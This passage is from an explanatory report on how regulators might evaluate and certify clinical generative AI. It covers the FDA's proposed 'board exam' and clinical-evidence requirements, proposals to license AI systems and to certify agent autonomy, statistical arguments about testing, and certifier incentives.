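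Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA approval, reports several of the FDA's examples. When a system only gives information, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting insulin or going to hospital with chest pain carries a lot. A system that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would also count excessive caution as an error, because a system does harm if it sends everyone to the emergency department.

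How much evidence is needed would depend on where a function falls on the two axes, but Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not specify how much each position would require.

#### An exam, then clinical evidence

The exam would test the complete product that users receive, not only the model behind it. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) lists five kinds of competence: clinical knowledge, analysis, safety, communication, and generalisability, meaning how well performance carries over to different patients and conditions. Innolitics gives the more detailed list of ten elements, which fall into four groups:

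| Group | What the exam would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across runs and rewordings; performance for different groups of patients |
| Work as an agent | Planning safely, noticing tool errors and asking a person before irreversible steps |

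Developers would choose the elements relevant to their product and set the methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The graders, whether human experts or AI models, would have to be independent of both the company seeking approval and the developer of the model being evaluated.

Because an exam can't fully show how a device will perform in care, the FDA would also ask for clinical evidence. The options are:

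- tests on past patient data
- shadow use
- sessions with actors trained to play patients
- clinicians' judgements of real cases
- a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

A device would not always need a prospective study, but the Oxford trial is a strong reason to require a study with real users for a tool that members of the public use alone.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA discusses how to test a device against acceptance criteria but not how a company should first work out those criteria for a product whose outputs vary.

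#### The reference clinician

The FDA suggests comparing many devices with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel can be a much higher standard because it can correct its members' individual mistakes. According to Digital Health Insights, the FDA also asks whether devices should be compared with generalists or specialists, and notes that for some uses the clinician and device should be tested together.

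The required margin determines how large the study has to be. Suppose the device handles 90% of cases correctly and the reference clinicians handle 88%. If each handles a separate set of 400 cases, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the study could easily fail to show that the device is at least as good. For an 80% chance of showing this, each would need about 3,000 cases. If the FDA only required the device to be no more than 5 points worse, about 250 each would be enough. Using the same cases for both would usually reduce these numbers.

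A comparison can also mislead if the cases are unusual. In November 2026, the agency that runs Medicare published a plan for clinical AI that includes a "better than today" standard. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* reports that the plan cites a Microsoft tool that diagnosed 85.5% of challenging cases correctly, compared with about 20% for practising doctors. That result provides little evidence about routine cases, where doctors do much better.

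#### Less evidence before approval, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies could periodically rerun the exam, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly supports this trade because studies before approval are expensive and test only one version of the product. Innolitics has a commercial interest, but its point about testing only one version is sound. Lenz notes that the FDA has allowed for such a trade in other guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

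Monitoring finds a problem only after it has reached patients. If clinicians review a random 1% of outputs, about 100 serious errors will occur for every one they see. That may be acceptable for advice on poison ivy but not for stroke treatment.

#### Responses and next steps

The FDA asked for comments by 19 October. *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, counts more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

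In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. It warns that if a small change in category brings much heavier requirements, companies will design products around the boundary instead of the risk. It also objects to broad claims of "competency" and wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device will perform.

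*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools.

The FDA's head of digital health has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks this could take months or years. Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA would need new powers. Lenz thinks the steps before approval fit existing processes and only the monitoring might require new authority, but according to the first Mondaq article, Congress would almost certainly have to change the law.

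In the meantime, companies can use the existing route for narrow products. Innolitics notes that in December 2025, the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a language model under clinician supervision. The model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol determines the medical decisions.

### Licences and autonomy certificates

Eric Bressman and three co-authors go further than the FDA by proposing to license clinical AI much as states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Their article appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 and was summarised by Penn LDI.

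An AI system would first pass "national board examinations" in a defined set of competencies and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as in a medical residency. Its licence would state which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of these functions to allow, and could withdraw permission if results fell below a set threshold. The developer would run updated tests every year and report clinical results. A board could put the system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke its licence, and would publish its decisions in a database.

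Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. The FDA could still assess systems before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 state boards.

Bressman and his co-authors would divide liability according to the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions and restricted licences, and the developer would become liable as the system gained autonomy. This proposal conflicts with what the provider groups told the FDA. A hospital controls whether its staff have time to review the output, but only the developer can correct the model, so making clinicians liable for faults they could not reasonably detect would not make it safer.

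#### Certifying how independently an agent acts

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a narrower document, an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate given its model, tools and environment. The developer submits a working agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will not exceed that level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs private tests and issues the certificate if the agent behaves as claimed. Adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment can invalidate the certificate.

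To find the right level, the evaluator sets a required success rate and first tests the agent without help. If the agent misses that rate, a person becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches it. For example, if the requirement is 95%, an agent might reach 82% alone, 91% when a person approves its actions, and 96% when it can also consult the person about its plans. It would then receive the third of the five levels, in which the user acts as a consultant.

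The order of the rounds matters, as it does when a hospital tests several scopes. Starting with the most autonomous level makes it more likely that a system will pass by luck and be certified for too much autonomy, so it is safer to start with the most human help and stop at the first failure.

The certificate does not by itself show that the agent is safe, because a user may approve its actions without reading them.

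### Where the comparison with people fails

Exams for people depend on tested and untested skills usually going together. As an invented example, suppose doctors' exam scores have a correlation of 0.7 with a skill the exam doesn't test. A doctor who scores one standard deviation above average should then be about 0.7 standard deviations above average in that skill. If the correlation among AI models is only 0.2, the same score implies an advantage of only 0.2 standard deviations. This difference shows why the FDA can't assume that a sample of tasks reveals as much about a model as about a person.

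Testing specific tasks, as the Chamber prefers, avoids some of this problem, but no list of tasks can cover everything a user might type. As a workable compromise modeled on hospital privileges, a regulator could approve only the functions that evaluators have tested and require the product to refuse other requests or pass them on. The exam would then also have to test whether the product stays within those limits, as the FDA suggests.

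A model's training data may also include the exam questions. Human candidates study past exams too, but they usually learn some medicine from them, and licensing bodies write new questions. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering shared benchmarks that several companies could use. These would make products easier to compare, but they would also give every developer the same test to train for.

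#### A candidate that changes

A doctor remains the same person after the licensing exam, although her knowledge may fade, whereas an AI product can change overnight if the supplier of its underlying model updates it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA might use the original assessment as a baseline and retest the product after changes. Some changes could go ahead without a new application if the company had agreed a plan for them in advance.

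The annual exams in the licensing proposal would be too infrequent for a product that changes every two months. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December.

AI has an advantage here because software can be tested far more often than a person can. Suppose a company tests a system with a 90% success rate on 1,000 newly drawn tasks every night, and raises an alarm if the score falls more than three standard errors below 90%. The company would get a false alarm about once every two years. If an update cut the true success rate to 85%, the company would have a 97% chance of detecting the drop on the first night.

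Evaluators can also look for rare errors in a model because they can easily repeat tests. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without an error, which would be impractical for a doctor but not for a model. This advantage is largest when software can grade the answers, and much smaller when doctors have to read each one. Repetition also does not make unrealistic tasks more realistic.

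#### Punishment and scale

The threat of losing a licence gives both doctors and AI developers a reason to be careful, but it does not necessarily change how an existing model behaves. Suspending an AI system's licence is more like recalling a product than disciplining a doctor.

Mistakenly licensing an AI system also affects more people than mistakenly licensing a doctor. Suppose a doctor makes 5,000 decisions a year, an AI system makes a million, and each makes one more serious error per 1,000 decisions than the standard allows. The doctor causes five extra errors a year and the system causes 1,000. This difference justifies requiring much stronger evidence about the system before a wide release.

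The same scale makes a faulty system easier to detect, provided that hospitals share their results. Five errors by one doctor could be bad luck, but 1,000 errors across many hospitals would form a clear pattern. A public database of failures could therefore be more useful for AI than for doctors. Regulators would need a plan for replacing a widely used system, because every hospital using it would lose the service at once if it were withdrawn.

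### Who pays the certifier

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent certification would help careful developers prove that their products are better, because without it buyers discount everyone's claims. A developer that openly documents its product's weaknesses also gives useful information to competitors and opponents in court. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

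Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to measure results in use, including benefits, as well as whether a company follows good procedures. Their report comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification, and they argue for the benefits of certification without testing a working scheme.

A certifier's profit motive can leave buyers less informed. *Certification Design with Common Values*, by Asseyer and Weksler, models a profit-maximising certifier that charges sellers to have their product tested. The certifier earns the most from a design under which only some sellers obtain evidence about their product. A seller with a bad result can then hide it, because buyers can't tell whether the seller failed the test or never took it. A regulator that wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers take, which would give buyers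 good reason to distrust a seller that showed no result.

The best evidence on dishonest reporting comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories had randomly assigned auditors, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked a sample of these auditors' readings, and the auditors later received extra pay for accuracy. They were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

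The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Emissions are also easier to recheck than an AI system's fitness for a job. Still, an AI regulator could copy the whole arrangement by charging developers a standard fee, assigning evaluators at random and repeating some of their tests. The FDA's suggestion that graders be independent would not reproduce this arrangement if developers could still choose their graders.

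#### Audit bills and voluntary pledges

In its original form, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depended on how strictly the attorney general supervised these organisations. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register can help expose dishonest auditors, but it does not set a standard for what auditors should measure.

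On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor can confirm that a company followed its internal controls without checking whether its capability scores are right, so the value of such an audit depends on whether the auditor also reruns tests.

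Anthropic also committed in September to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access could see evidence that usually only the developer has, such as unreported test results. But they would be in a weak position if the company could end their access or block publication after an unfavourable finding.
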